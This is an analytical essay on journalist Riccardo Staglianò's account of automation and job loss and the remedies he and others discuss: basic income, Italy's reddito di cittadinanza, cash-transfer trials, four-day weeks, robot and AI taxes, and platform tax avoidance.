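# Riccardo Staglianò on remedies for automation: basic income, robot taxes and redistribution

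## Staglianò's account of how automation takes work and income

Riccardo Staglianò, born in Viareggio in 1968, is an Italian journalist who writes about technology, work and inequality. He is a correspondent for *Il Venerdì*, the weekly magazine of the newspaper *la Repubblica*, and taught new media at the Third University of Rome from 2000 to 2010, according to the Festival dell'Economia's speaker page, *Riccardo Staglianò*. Since 2016 he has argued that machines, internet companies and concentrated wealth are taking income away from workers, and that politics can do something about it. His books and talks present remedies, some his own and some other people's, including cash payments from the state and taxes on robots and the very rich.

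Technological unemployment is job loss caused by machines or software doing the work, with no new jobs to absorb the people displaced. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. A minimum income goes only to people below an income threshold, usually with conditions attached (Italy's *reddito di cittadinanza*, literally "citizenship income", was a minimum income despite its name). A robot tax falls on machines or software that replace workers, or on the firms that use them. A wealth tax, in Italian *patrimoniale*, falls on what a person owns, not what they earn in a year. Italians often argue about the *patrimoniale*, and Bellanca (2026), in *La patrimoniale non esiste*, thinks they should drop the label and ask what wealth to tax, above what threshold and with which instruments.

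Staglianò, who still calls himself an enthusiast, welcomed digital technology before he began to criticize it. In 1994 he was translating Nicholas Negroponte's *Wired* column for a small Italian review, and three years later he published a handbook to the internet. In *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò (2016) remembers cheering for last-minute flights on Expedia, discounted books on Amazon and free music from Napster. Then the travel agencies and bookshops near his home began to close, and he decided that these apparent gifts had contributed to the closures.

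Over ten years, Staglianò's books gradually shifted in subject from automation to the owners of wealth. *Al posto tuo* ("In your place") is about machines and websites that replace workers. *Lavoretti* ("Little jobs") (Staglianò, 2018) is about the gig economy, in which people are paid by the task for work assigned through platforms. Platforms are companies that take a commission for matching customers, through a website or app, with people who supply labour, rooms or rides. Books on Airbnb (2020) and technology billionaires (2022) followed. In *Hanno vinto i ricchi* ("The rich have won"), Staglianò (2024) asked why Italian wages had shrunk, and in *Tassare i milionari* ("Taxing the millionaires"), Staglianò (2026) examined the growth of Italian fortunes.

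### The argument of *Al posto tuo*

Staglianò begins by accepting that, in the past, workers who lost their jobs to machines could find work elsewhere. When a plough replaced a farm labourer, the extra wealth that ploughs produced helped to create factory jobs, and after a while he found one. Later, people who lost factory jobs could move into services.

He argues that this no longer works because machines, which used to do only physical work, now do mental work as well. A worker who loses a manufacturing job finds no work in a call centre either, because software answers the phone. He says the professions are also at risk, and lists doctors, lawyers, journalists, financial analysts and university professors. At a debate in Trento in June 2016, summarised in the Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Growth without employment* (2016), he cited Narrative Science, a program that drafted financial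 and sports articles from data, and Sedasys, a machine that cut the cost of an anaesthetic from $2,000 to $200 by doing without the doctor.

The argument depends on the next sector failing to take people in, not on machines destroying more jobs than they used to. His best evidence was a figure from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey showing that high-tech firms founded after 2000 employed only 0.5% of American workers, even though the new industry was rich.

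Online markets tend towards winner-takes-all, where one company gets nearly everything and the rest get very little. Staglianò's example is Google, with over 90% of searches. One lecturer can teach a class of 100,000 online, and Instagram could serve hundreds of millions of users with thirteen employees. The jobs lost to these economies of scale are mostly middle-class, and the gains go to whoever owns the winning company. He often compares Instagram with Kodak, which had 140,000 employees, but the comparison is loose, since in Trento he gave Instagram's figure as 600.

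Consumers also contribute to the loss of work and income. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Staglianò in an interview that people love free music and then protest when a friend in an orchestra runs out of work. Each purchase saves the buyer a little money or time, but somebody later loses wages as a result.

Staglianò points out that productivity and employment in the economy as a whole rose more or less together until about 2000, when employment flattened while productivity kept climbing. He calls this the Great Decoupling. Gosetti (2018), in *Guardare “dentro” il lavoro*, a note on both early books, finds the passage interesting but declines to say whether work is ending or will just move elsewhere, as it has before. The two trends can't settle that question because they don't show what caused the split. Allen (2021), in a history of inequality in Britain and the United States,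 agrees that robots and computers replaced routine factory jobs, but adds that demand moved from goods to services and that imports rose.

Staglianò's favourite illustration is Rome's Termini station, a few hundred metres from where he lives. It once had 24 ticket windows. By the time of the book it had 16, and a dozen self-service machines had replaced the missing ones, with many more around the halls. The railway company, Trenitalia, told him there were 104 machines. A machine issues about 500 tickets a day and costs "a few tens of thousands of euros", maintenance included. A clerk issues about 200 in a shift and costs at least double that sum every year.

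The clerk costs at least twice as much as the machine and sells two fifths as many tickets, so each ticket sold at the window costs at least five times as much. A company that looks only at costs would choose the machine. This calculation ignores the clerk's days off and covers only the first year. If the machine's price is paid once, as Staglianò's wording suggests, the gap widens every year after that.

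It is less clear what happened to the clerks. Trenitalia said that they had come out from behind the glass to help customers. A trade unionist told Staglianò that they had retired and nobody had replaced them, though Staglianò notes that the same man had counted only a quarter of the machines. In both accounts, the company had fired nobody. Staglianò predicts that it will, but if the unionist was right, it may never need to. In that case, the people who lose out are those who would have applied for the next vacancy, and they don't appear in any list of redundancies.

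### Two premises behind the remedies

Staglianò writes that work gives people not only money but, above all, an identity. He cites the political scientist Cristobal Young for the claim that losing work does more social harm than divorce. He rejects the idea of a happy future without work, and points to Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a supercomputer makes the decisions and most people stay at home killing time. This is a problem for any remedy that consists only of cash, since a monthly payment can replace a wage without giving people a sense of purpose.

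He also believes that people can steer the web and robots, unlike earthquakes, but that they can't stop technology and shouldn't try to. He wants people to take back control of it. *That place is gone* (2016), the Festival della Mente's blurb for one of his talks, makes the point more urgently, saying that the outcome is not inevitable as long as "we take some radical countermeasures". His opposition to stopping technology rules out smashing or banning the machines, and leaves taxes, laws and transfers.

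Giuliano Poletti, then Italy's labour minister, heard the case in Trento and drew a different lesson. He compared the modern economy to cycling, where you cannot stop and can only go forward, and warned that Italy would lose more time if it stayed on the defensive. Staglianò would agree that the economy cannot stop, but he and Poletti disagree over whether anyone should steer it.

### "Technology has always replaced workers"

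After *Al posto tuo* came out, audiences kept raising two objections. The first was that technology has been taking jobs since the first industrial revolution, yet people still get by. The second was that the United States was at full employment, so jobs were not being stolen. *Lavoretti* as a whole serves as an answer to the second objection, arguing that there is work but platforms pay very little for it.

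Staglianò replies to the historical objection that the combination of machine learning (software that improves by finding patterns in examples) and huge stores of data really is new. Google Translate went from ridiculous to surprisingly accurate after processing billions of pages by the European Union's official translators. He also lists famous people who are worried, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Tim Berners-Lee. Their concern is a reason to take the question seriously, but it is hardly evidence about employment.

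Staglianò argues that people who cite the steam loom as reassurance overlook what it was like to live through that period. He cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, according to whom wages fell after 1770 and took 60 to 70 years to start growing again.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in a column excerpted on Marginal Revolution (2017), gives the same account of Clark's estimates, in which English real wages may have dropped about 10% between 1770 and 1810 and sustained gains took 60 to 70 years to arrive. But Cowen puts part of the blame on war, which had little to do with mechanization. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, presents Clark's figures as the more optimistic picture of the nineteenth century, with wages by the 1860s probably 50% higher than those of earlier workers. Allen, by contrast, finds that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 while output per worker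 grew.

The figures hardest to reconcile with Staglianò's account come from Nicholas Crafts, whose work the American think tank ITIF (2020) uses to argue against sceptics of new technology. Crafts estimates that wages rose 12% between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose 16%. On that reading, workers received most of the gains, but the gains were small because productivity was growing by less than 0.4% a year.

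However, averages do not show what happens to the people Staglianò has in mind. MIT Stone Center (2026) summarises research by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on the weavers of early industrial Britain. Handloom weavers gained when machines took over spinning and yarn became cheaper, but their pay and conditions got worse when factories mechanised weaving. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, had believed machines were bound to benefit workers, but he changed his mind after watching the weavers' living standards collapse.

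The Clark argument holds up reasonably well as a claim about a long and painful transition. It supports the thesis of *Al posto tuo* much less, and may even count against it, because wages eventually recovered and other sectors absorbed people. Tito Boeri, scientific director of the Trento economics festival, made this point in a text that La Busa (2018) carried, noting that people have announced the end of work hundreds of times, yet the share of people in employment rose almost everywhere during the twentieth century. The difference matters for policy because supporting people through a few bad decades is not the same as providing an income for people who will never be needed again.

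### The forecasts of 2016 and the evidence since

In the slides for a talk also called *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò cited predictions of how many jobs automation could take: 47% of jobs, 5 million by 2020 (World Economic Forum), 7 million by 2025 (McKinsey) and 15 million (Andy Haldane of the Bank of England). In the book he added 3.5 million drivers whom self-driving lorries would put out of work. *Anche i robot vogliono il reddito di base* (Ciccarelli, 2016), a generally sympathetic essay, called such predictions suggestive but still to be verified. Ciccarelli expected other jobs to appear around the machines, but fewer of them, with worse pay and no protection, a view closer to *Lavoretti* than to *Al posto tuo*.

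Frey and his colleague Michael Osborne based the 47% figure on a rating of 702 occupations by how far machines could technically do them. They did not estimate whether or when employers would use the machines, and ten years later, far fewer than 47% of American jobs have gone. Other researchers put the share of jobs open to automation at about 9%, as Coro and Pejcic report, adding that machines could take over most occupations only in part.

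The forecast that 5 million jobs would be lost by 2020 is hard to check. American unemployment was at about a fifty-year low just before the pandemic, so there was no wave of mass joblessness, and robots did not cause the job losses of 2020. Five million jobs is also a small number when spread over more than a dozen large economies (the United States alone had around 150 million people in work), so the loss would have looked much less alarming in the employment statistics than the forecast sounded.

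Staglianò's claims about which jobs automation threatens are better supported. In *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale*, a review of the research, Passerini and Seghezzi (2026) find that highly skilled and highly paid occupations tend to be the most exposed to AI, with business, finance, computing, mathematics and education at the top. In 2016 many people still thought of automation as something that happened to factory workers. Exposed jobs won't necessarily be replaced, though, and firms so far use AI for far less than it could do.

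The clearest sign of damage is among beginners. Passerini and Seghezzi cite an American finding that entry-level openings in the most exposed occupations fell by about 14% after the launch of ChatGPT, with new graduates hit hardest. Another study they cite found that entry-level employment fell where AI mainly automates tasks and held up where it mainly helps people do them. The evidence that AI caused these declines is still incomplete, but the pattern closely resembles the unionist's account of Termini, where older staff finish their careers and are not replaced.

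Italy has not followed the American pattern so far. Demand for entry-level roles there seems to be rising, according to Passerini and Seghezzi. In *L'IA nel mercato del lavoro italiano*, Sacchi, Buzzelli and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Italian firms using AI rose from 8% in 2024 to 16.4% in 2025. In eight large companies that adopted AI early, they found reorganised roles but no net replacement of staff. This is only partly reassuring, because they interviewed managers and a digital industry association commissioned the work. They also cite recent studies that found declines in junior posts in technical, creative and data jobs. These findings mostly describe 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have become much more capable since, so a stable Italian labour market in 2025 is weak evidence about 2027.

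Italy's falling wages are hard to attribute to automation, which is another problem for Staglianò's diagnosis. In *Hanno vinto i ricchi* he reproduces OECD data in which average Italian wages fell 2.9% between 1990 and 2020, the only fall among 22 European countries, while German wages rose 33% and French wages 31%. AI can't explain the fall, because hardly any Italian firms were using it. Technology in general doesn't easily explain it either, since Sacchi and colleagues describe Italy as having long lagged in innovation, and Germany and France had the web and robots too. By 2026 Staglianò himself was describing the past forty years as a total war by capital on workers, which is a claim about power and politics much more than about automation.

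## Basic income, the reddito di cittadinanza and shorter hours

Staglianò's clearest statement on income support is in the prologue to *Hanno vinto i ricchi*, his book about Italian wages. Staglianò (2024) complains that the governing majority in parliament blocked a proposal for a legal minimum wage. He says that a minimum wage, like the reddito di cittadinanza, was certainly no solution to the structural causes of Italy's weakness, but would certainly have helped. So he approves of a means-tested benefit as partial help for a country with low wages. He doesn't mention automation or a universal payment there.

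It is hard to find a sentence in which Staglianò asks for a universal basic income. *Al posto tuo* describes several versions of the idea, and the passage Ciccarelli quotes from it is sarcastic. Staglianò wrote that Silicon Valley likes basic income as long as someone else pays for it, and that its libertarians would ideally replace all federal economic aid with cheques for individuals. That is an objection to one version of basic income, in which poor people could lose more in services than they gain in cash. Ciccarelli supports basic income as a way of drawing money out of the financial bubble around the new economy, but that is the reviewer's own conclusion.

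Basic income comes up again in *Lavoretti*, where Staglianò reports that the only prospect that seems to shake Elon Musk is artificial intelligence replacing so many jobs that governments have to hand out a basic income to prevent a civil war. Staglianò uses the remark to persuade readers that the threat is serious, but he doesn't say that governments should make the payment. Musk has since become an advocate, and in a post reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk's idea* he called for a "high universal income" paid by federal cheque. Staglianò's old question about who pays applies to this proposal too.

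Staglianò did not recommend basic income on other occasions when he might have. The only remedy in the slides for his talk on automation is "serve la politica" ("politics is needed"). In *Solo lo Stato ci può salvare*, written for *Il Venerdì*, Staglianò (2020) asked the economist Joseph Stiglitz what to do about inequality, and neither man brought up basic income. Stiglitz wanted to raise the lowest incomes, strengthen unions and antitrust authorities, tax the rich more, and have the state guarantee health care, education, housing and pensions. He also expected investment in green energy to create enough jobs to offset those lost to automation.

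### The argument from automation

People who see basic income as the answer to automation usually begin by assuming that machines will destroy jobs faster than the economy creates new ones. The machines keep producing, but the money employers used to pay in wages goes to the machines' owners, so people who lose their wages need another source of income. The American entrepreneur Martin Ford makes this case in Bollettino ADAPT's *I robot distruggeranno il lavoro, quindi serve il reddito minimo garantito*, where he says that only a guaranteed and universal income can protect people from job losses caused by technology. A speech published by BIN Italia (2020), the Italian branch of the Basic Income Network, calls separating income from work the single most important thing to do.

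The assumption about jobs is the weakest part of the argument. According to the speech, human labour in the United States had already peaked years earlier, but in early 2020 more Americans had jobs than ever before. The assumption about output is safer, since a company that replaces a clerk with a machine normally wants to sell just as many tickets at a lower cost.

If the assumption about jobs proved right, Italy would have a particular problem, because it funds much of its welfare state from contributions on wages. Bollettino ADAPT's *L'anestesia di cittadinanza* concedes this point, although ADAPT, an Italian centre for labour studies, is generally hostile to income without work. It says that in a future with much less work, contributions would be too small and irregular to support welfare, and the state would have to guarantee a decent life to people without jobs by redistributing the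 income of rich, high-tech multinationals. ADAPT and the supporters of basic income therefore disagree partly about the forecast, and better evidence about jobs could narrow their disagreement.

Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't by itself justify paying everyone, because a minimum income would also reach people without wages and would cost much less. Supporters of a universal payment need a further argument, usually that a means-tested benefit shrinks when a recipient starts to earn, so taking a job may bring in little extra. Ciccarelli reports that the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs also values basic income because it would free people from having to accept badly paid work. That argument doesn't depend on robots and would apply equally to the couriers and drivers in *Lavoretti*, who already have work.

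Cash is less able to replace the identity that Staglianò believes work gives people. Cristobal Young, whom he cites on the social cost of losing a job, followed American households over many years and found that unemployment benefit did little to relieve the distress of job loss. Even a new job relieved only part of it. If Young is right, a monthly payment could keep a redundant clerk out of poverty but still leave them miserable.

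However, the misery may depend on what other people expect. The German economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became happier when their status changed from unemployed to retired, although they had no more work than before. A society in which few people had jobs might judge joblessness less harshly, and cash would then do more good than it does now. This is speculative, because no rich country has had so few people in work.

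The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed, as a compromise, a "participation income" for people who contribute to society, for example by caring for a relative, studying or volunteering. This fits Staglianò's premise better than an unconditional payment, since it gives people something to do and recognition for doing it. But officials would have to decide what counts as a contribution, and supporters of basic income want to get rid of that kind of policing.

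### The Five Star Movement and its critics

In Italy the Five Star Movement, founded by the comedian Beppe Grillo and Gianroberto Casaleggio, made the argument from automation part of its programme. According to Blitz quotidiano, Gianroberto's son Davide, who ran the party's online platform, told the *Corriere della Sera* that by 2054 many jobs would be gone, people would spend only 1% of their lives working, and everyone would need support.

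An eighty-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, so 1% is 7,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Someone who works full time for 35 years today works about 60,000 hours. Casaleggio was therefore predicting that working time would fall by nearly nine tenths in less than forty years, a far more extreme claim than any Staglianò has made about jobs.

Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Perché non è vero che chi ha un reddito non fa più* presents this future as good news, while Staglianò calls much the same future a dystopia. The post says that citizens of ancient Athens had time for politics and art because slaves did the heavy work, and that robots could be the slaves of a "New Renaissance". It concludes that people should start to separate the idea of an income from that of a job.

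Casaleggio hoped that handing out money would lead people to buy what the machines produce. In *L'ultimo seguace del fordismo*, the philosopher Mari (2019) objected, following John Maynard Keynes, that people may save the money instead. The objection has some force against a payment to everybody, because well-off people would save much of it, but less against a benefit for poor households, who generally spend most of what they receive.

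ADAPT made a moral objection in Bollettino ADAPT's *Volete davvero una Repubblica fondata sul sussidio (e non sul lavoro)?*, which set out the automation argument and answered that people would lose the dignity of work. The title asks whether Italians really want a republic founded on subsidy, a play on article 1 of the constitution, which founds the republic on work. Another Bollettino ADAPT article, *Il reddito senza lavoro è un inganno travestito da solidarietà*, calls income without work a deception dressed up as solidarity.

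In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò makes his own joke about article 1 of the constitution, asking whether Italians are ready to rewrite it as "founded on the little job". He and ADAPT both value work for more than the wage, but here he is criticising bad jobs, not benefits. Nothing he has written suggests that he took his views on income from Casaleggio or Grillo.

### How the reddito di cittadinanza worked

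The benefit the Five Star Movement introduced was not universal. Before the scheme began, Valigia Blu's *Il reddito di base è una cosa seria* (2018) pointed out that the party's bill covered only households below an income threshold.

Payments began in April 2019. A household qualified if its income, savings and property were all low enough, and foreigners also needed ten years' residence in Italy, according to a guide by CNOS-FAP (2023), a federation of training centres. The state then topped up the household's income to a set level. In *Quel reddito non sta sul divano*, the sociologist Saraceno (2021) corrected the president of Campania, who had claimed that recipients got 700 euros a month. A person living alone got at most 500 euros, and only with no income or savings, though help towards rent could raise this to 780. Each additional adult raised the 500 by 40% and each child by 20%,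 so a couple with two young children could receive up to 900 euros (500 × 1.8) plus the rent supplement.

Recipients who could work had to sign an agreement with a job centre and accept one of the first three suitable offers. They could refuse jobs that paid up to about 850 euros a month, according to Blitz quotidiano. For every 100 euros a recipient earned from a new job, the benefit fell by 80 euros at first and by the full 100 after the next annual reassessment.

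Saraceno chaired the committee that evaluated the scheme, and in 2021 she presented ten proposals for changing it. In an interview (Ciccarelli 2021, *Chiara Saraceno*), she complained that the rules shortchanged large families and that making people take jobs 250 kilometres from home was unrealistic and unjust. She also wanted to halve the ten-year residence requirement, which she called the longest in the world. The government kept the basic design but tightened the checks and penalties.

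To help recipients find work, the state hired about 3,000 advisers, known as "navigators", on temporary contracts. Their record appears to have been poor. By the end of October 2020, about 1.37 million recipients were obliged to sign a work agreement. According to the national employment agency, ANPAL, about 352,000 of them had held at least one job since applying, and about 193,000 were still in work. These figures don't show how many found their jobs through the scheme. The pandemic also makes them hard to judge, because the government suspended the work conditions for part of that year. When Mario Draghi's government found new money for the benefit in 2021, it showed no interest in renewing the navigators' contracts, according to L'Indipendente's *Intervista a un Navigator, esemplare di una specie in estinzione* (2021).

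Saraceno told Ciccarelli that the real problem was a lack of demand for labour, and no adviser can place people in jobs that don't exist. This also makes the scheme an odd response to automation, because if Casaleggio's forecast was right, the navigators would have fewer and fewer jobs to offer. Even if the forecast was wrong, Italy still needed a minimum income because many Italians were poor.

Some employers complained that the benefit interfered with the labour market. Montebugnoli (2023), in *Il bambino e l'acqua sporca del Reddito di cittadinanza*, thinks that their complaints, properly examined, support the case for a true basic income. Employers disliked the idea that people might turn down their job offers, but for supporters of basic income, the ability to do so is a large part of its appeal. Cacciapaglia (2024), in *Reddito di cittadinanza altro che divano*, also criticizes the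 scheme from the left, calling it selective and even discriminatory because it tied what should be a social right to a programme for getting people into work.

The scheme did better at reducing poverty. Istat, the national statistics office, estimated that the reddito di cittadinanza and the emergency benefits of 2020 together kept about a million people out of absolute poverty that year. The cost is more disputed. The director of INPS, the agency that paid the benefit, said in December 2023 that it had cost about 34 billion euros since it began and that households had received an average of 540 euros a month. L'Indipendente's *Le bufale del governo e dei suoi media sui numeri del Reddito* (2023) calls both figures completely wrong. They are at least consistent with each other, since together they imply about 1.1 million households in an average month, close to the number INPS was reporting.

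A universal payment of 500 euros a month to each of Italy's roughly 50 million adults would cost 300 billion euros a year, more than thirty times what the reddito di cittadinanza cost in its most expensive year. The net cost would be lower, because the state could take much of the money back from better-off people in tax. Even so, rearranging existing benefits could not fund it, so supporters tend to look to taxes on robots or large fortunes.

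Giorgia Meloni's government ended the scheme in stages. The constitutional lawyer Tripodina (2023) dates the start to 31 July 2023, when households the government considered able to work began to lose their payments. The abolition was complete by the end of that year. Tripodina objects that a country should never go backwards on social rights, particularly one that was the last in the European Union to introduce a minimum income.

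Two benefits replaced it. The *assegno di inclusione* ("inclusion allowance") goes to poor households that include a child, a disabled person, someone over 60 or someone in the care of social services. Other poor adults can get the *supporto per la formazione e il lavoro* ("support for training and work"). It began at 350 euros a month for up to a year, and they receive it only while they take part in training or similar activities. A childless 45-year-old clerk replaced by a machine, the kind of person *Al posto tuo* is about, falls into this second group once unemployment insurance runs out, and so now gets Italy's weakest long-term protection.

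### Trials of unconditional cash

Finland ran the best-known European trial in 2017 and 2018. It picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and gave them 560 euros a month in place of their usual unemployment benefit. They kept the whole payment if they found a job, whereas the ordinary benefit was paid only if they were not working (Vartiainen, 2017, *Can a jobless pay packet work?*). The trial therefore tested whether people would work more if they lost no benefits by working.

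Recipients did work more, but only slightly. Their employment hardly differed from the comparison group's in the first year. In the second, they worked about 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. Even this gain is uncertain, because the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployed people in 2018, which may have affected the comparison. McKinsey's *An experiment to inform universal basic income* notes that researchers disputed the trial's methods and conclusions.

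Recipients also reported greater satisfaction with their lives and less mental strain, although most hadn't found steady work. This suggests that unconditional cash relieves part of the harm of unemployment, but the evidence is weak because fewer than a third of recipients, and an even smaller share of the comparison group, answered the survey.

A larger American trial gave more money for longer. From late 2020 the research organisation OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Employment was about two percentage points lower among those who got the larger sum than in the comparison group, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, a difference equal to roughly an eighth of the $12,000 they received each year.

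That effect is moderate, and it supports neither the picture of recipients lying on the sofa nor Grillo's New Renaissance. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in job quality and no clear increase in education, except perhaps among the youngest.

Both trials measured how people behave when they get cash in an economy that still has plenty of jobs. They can't show how people would live on a permanent income if the jobs were gone, which is what the automation argument is about.

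### Shorter hours

Staglianò seems to have said very little about shorter working hours. Shorter hours would suit his premises in one respect, since sharing the remaining work would let more people keep the identity he thinks a job provides.

In Italy, Maurizio Landini, the leader of the CGIL union, has argued for shorter hours. Bollettino ADAPT's *Settimana corta o weekend lungo?* quotes him arguing that technology is raising profits and productivity, and that workers should receive part of the gain as free time. He proposes a four-day week for workers, while allowing factories to run for up to six days.

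If output per hour rises by 25%, four days produce as much as five did, and the employer can pay the same weekly wage without losing anything. If productivity doesn't rise, the same wage for four days makes each hour of work 25% more expensive, which gives a company like Trenitalia another reason to buy a machine. *Tutto in quattro giorni la grande riorganizzazione del lavoro* (2022) argues that some campaigners get this backwards when they claim that shorter hours will raise productivity, because higher productivity is what makes shorter hours affordable.

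A British trial in 2022 gave the campaigners some support. About 2,900 people at 61 firms cut their hours for six months on full pay. Staff reported less stress and burnout, revenue held steady on average among the firms that supplied figures, and 56 of the 61 firms kept the shorter week afterwards. Creatori di futuro's *Dipendenti meno stressati, ricavi in crescita* quotes an employee of one participating charity who had not expected her colleagues to be so enthusiastic.

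However, these firms had volunteered, most of them were small, and there was no comparison group. Average hours fell from 38 to 34, which is less than a fifth. The trial also didn't test whether shorter hours create jobs for people whom machines have displaced, since the aim was to produce the same output with the existing staff.

In Italy, Luxottica, Lamborghini and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo have signed agreements on a short working week or introduced one. Intesa employees can work four days of nine hours, which changes their timetable more than their total hours. Bollettino ADAPT's *Settimana lavorativa di quattro giorni e mestieri di serie A e serie* (2023) raises the concern that such arrangements will divide occupations into first and second class. Gig workers would be near the bottom of any such ranking, because a courier paid per delivery has no weekly wage to protect and earns nothing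 on a day off.

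## Taxing robots and making platforms pay

In February 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the news site Quartz that governments should tax companies for using robots. He argued that a person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays tax on that income, and that if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Gates wanted the tax to slow automation and pay for jobs elsewhere, according to IT Pro's *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates*. These aims conflict, because a tax that stops companies from buying robots raises no money from them.

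In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò stresses that Gates did not mean his robot tax proposal as a provocation. Staglianò treats it, like Musk's remark about basic income, as a sign that the threat is serious. He doesn't say whether Italy should have a robot tax or who would pay it.

The European Parliament, however, had turned down a robot tax the day before Quartz published the interview. Lazzaris (2020) reports that in Italy, Tiziana Bocchi of the UIL union rejected Gates's suggestion and wanted a much broader industrial and tax policy.

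### What counts as a robot?

Gates imagined one robot doing one worker's job, which makes the tax easy to calculate. It is harder to calculate for the ticket machines at Termini station. By Staglianò's figures, each machine sells as many tickets in a day as two and a half clerks do in a shift, so the station's 104 machines do the work of 260 clerks. But the station lost only eight ticket windows, so it isn't obvious whether the railway should pay tax for the 260 clerks or the eight windows.

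Suppose the tax office treated each machine as replacing two and a half clerks, that a clerk costs 50,000 euros a year, and that tax and contributions take half of that. A machine that cost 25,000 euros would then owe about 62,500 euros every year. It would still be cheaper than the clerks, who would cost 125,000 euros a year, so the tax would raise a good deal of money without getting any of them rehired.

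A ticket app is harder to tax, because it runs on the passenger's phone and the passenger does the typing a clerk used to do. Google Translate, one of Staglianò's examples, is even harder to tax, because the servers may be in another country and a freelance translator who stops getting commissions has no employer who can be charged for the replacement. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) raise the same difficulty about electricity. They ask whether electricity is AI-related if a data centre uses it to produce search results that later help to train an AI model.

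South Korea's so-called robot tax was a cut in an existing tax credit for companies that invested in automation, so officials didn't need a new definition of a robot.

### The economists' case

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) presents the best-known economic model of a robot tax. It defines robots by their effects, as anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive. A ticket machine qualifies, and the app probably does too. Translation software fits the definition poorly because translating is hardly routine work.

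In the model, robots keep getting cheaper and routine workers' pay falls behind. The government wants to help these workers, but it can only see what people earn, not which jobs they are able to do. If it gives generous support to everyone on a clerk's income, highly paid people may choose to work only the few hours they need to earn that much. A robot tax makes this less tempting by narrowing the gap in hourly pay, so the government can afford to give routine workers more. However, the tax also leads companies to use fewer machines than would be efficient.

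The best rate is 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. The tax helps older routine workers, who chose their occupation before the robots came and can't change it now. Once they have retired, it would only encourage young people to train for routine jobs. At 5.1%, the railway would owe about 1,300 euros when it bought the 25,000-euro ticket machine, far less than it would owe every year under Gates's principle.

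Rebelo and colleagues also reject Gates's reason for the tax. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. That seems right as long as the state can tax the extra output.

Joseph Stiglitz, whom Staglianò later interviewed about inequality, opposed taxing robots because he thought it would discourage innovation. He preferred to tax the companies that sell AI and have the most market power, such as Google and Apple, according to AGI (2017), an Italian news agency. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) reach a similar position in *The future of tax policy*. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to the AI company Anthropic.) They would not tax the machines, but they would tax the services that people buy from them, so a passenger using a ticket machine at Termini would pay a little more for the ticket. They would also tax rents, meaning returns above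 what is needed to make an investment worthwhile.

A newer argument for taxing robots is that when a company replaces a worker, the worker has less to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) works out a tax to correct this. If there are ten similar companies and a layoff cuts total spending by 100 euros, the company responsible loses only 10 euros of sales, so it should pay a tax of 90 euros. Each company would then bear the full loss it causes and would automate less. But the tax office would have to know how much work each company had automated, which again raises the question of what to count.

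The case for a tax may also get stronger as AI moves into office work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, because they are easy to audit. A token tax would apply to a chatbot that translates contracts but not to the ticket machine.

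### OpenAI takes up the idea

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a policy paper that revived the idea of a robot tax. The paper suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and exploring "taxes related to automated labor", Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI shares Gates's worry. It expects income to move from wages to profits, which could erode the taxes that pay for programmes such as Social Security, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*. The proposals are still far from becoming a bill, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory".

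The Italian economist Zamagni (2026), in *Il lavoro umano nella “Magnifica Humanitas”*, distrusts OpenAI's proposals. He writes that in Roosevelt's New Deal, politicians and social movements made the reforms and regulated companies, whereas here a company is proposing remedies for its own effects. He also objects that OpenAI treats the disruption as inevitable and never asks whether racing towards superintelligence is right. This second objection partly applies to Staglianò, who also thinks people can't stop technology, although he wants politics to steer it.

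A more practical problem is that a robot tax can miss the profits from AI software. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where physical robots work locally but the most valuable AI software belongs to a foreign company. A 15% robot tax raises about 1.5% of national output from the machines but nothing from the software profits, because those leave the country as licence fees. Staglianò had complained for years about companies that own hardly any machines moving profits abroad in much the same way.

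### How platforms avoid paying

Staglianò argues much more directly for making platforms pay. *Lavoretti* calls the phrase "sharing economy" a linguistic fraud, because the platforms' owners take most of the earnings and leave little for the workers. He contrasts Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick, who made about seven billion dollars in five years, with Uber drivers who slept in car parks near San Francisco airport to be first in line for good fares. He calls the owners Olympic champions of tax avoidance and warns that at some point the welfare state will not hold.

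In a later chapter on labour platforms, in *Piattaforme di lavoro (e di lotta)*, Staglianò (2024) explains the mechanism. On a 20-euro fare, Uber keeps a 25% commission, or 5 euros. The driver gets the other 15, which has to cover the car, petrol, insurance and time spent waiting. The commission goes to a Dutch subsidiary, which passes most of it to a second Dutch subsidiary as royalties. Royalties aren't taxed, so very little is left to declare. Because Uber treats the driver as self-employed, it also pays no social contributions on the driver's 15 euros.

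The state therefore loses twice, and may lose a third time when the driver grows old with a small pension and needs help. Staglianò asks who will pay for it.

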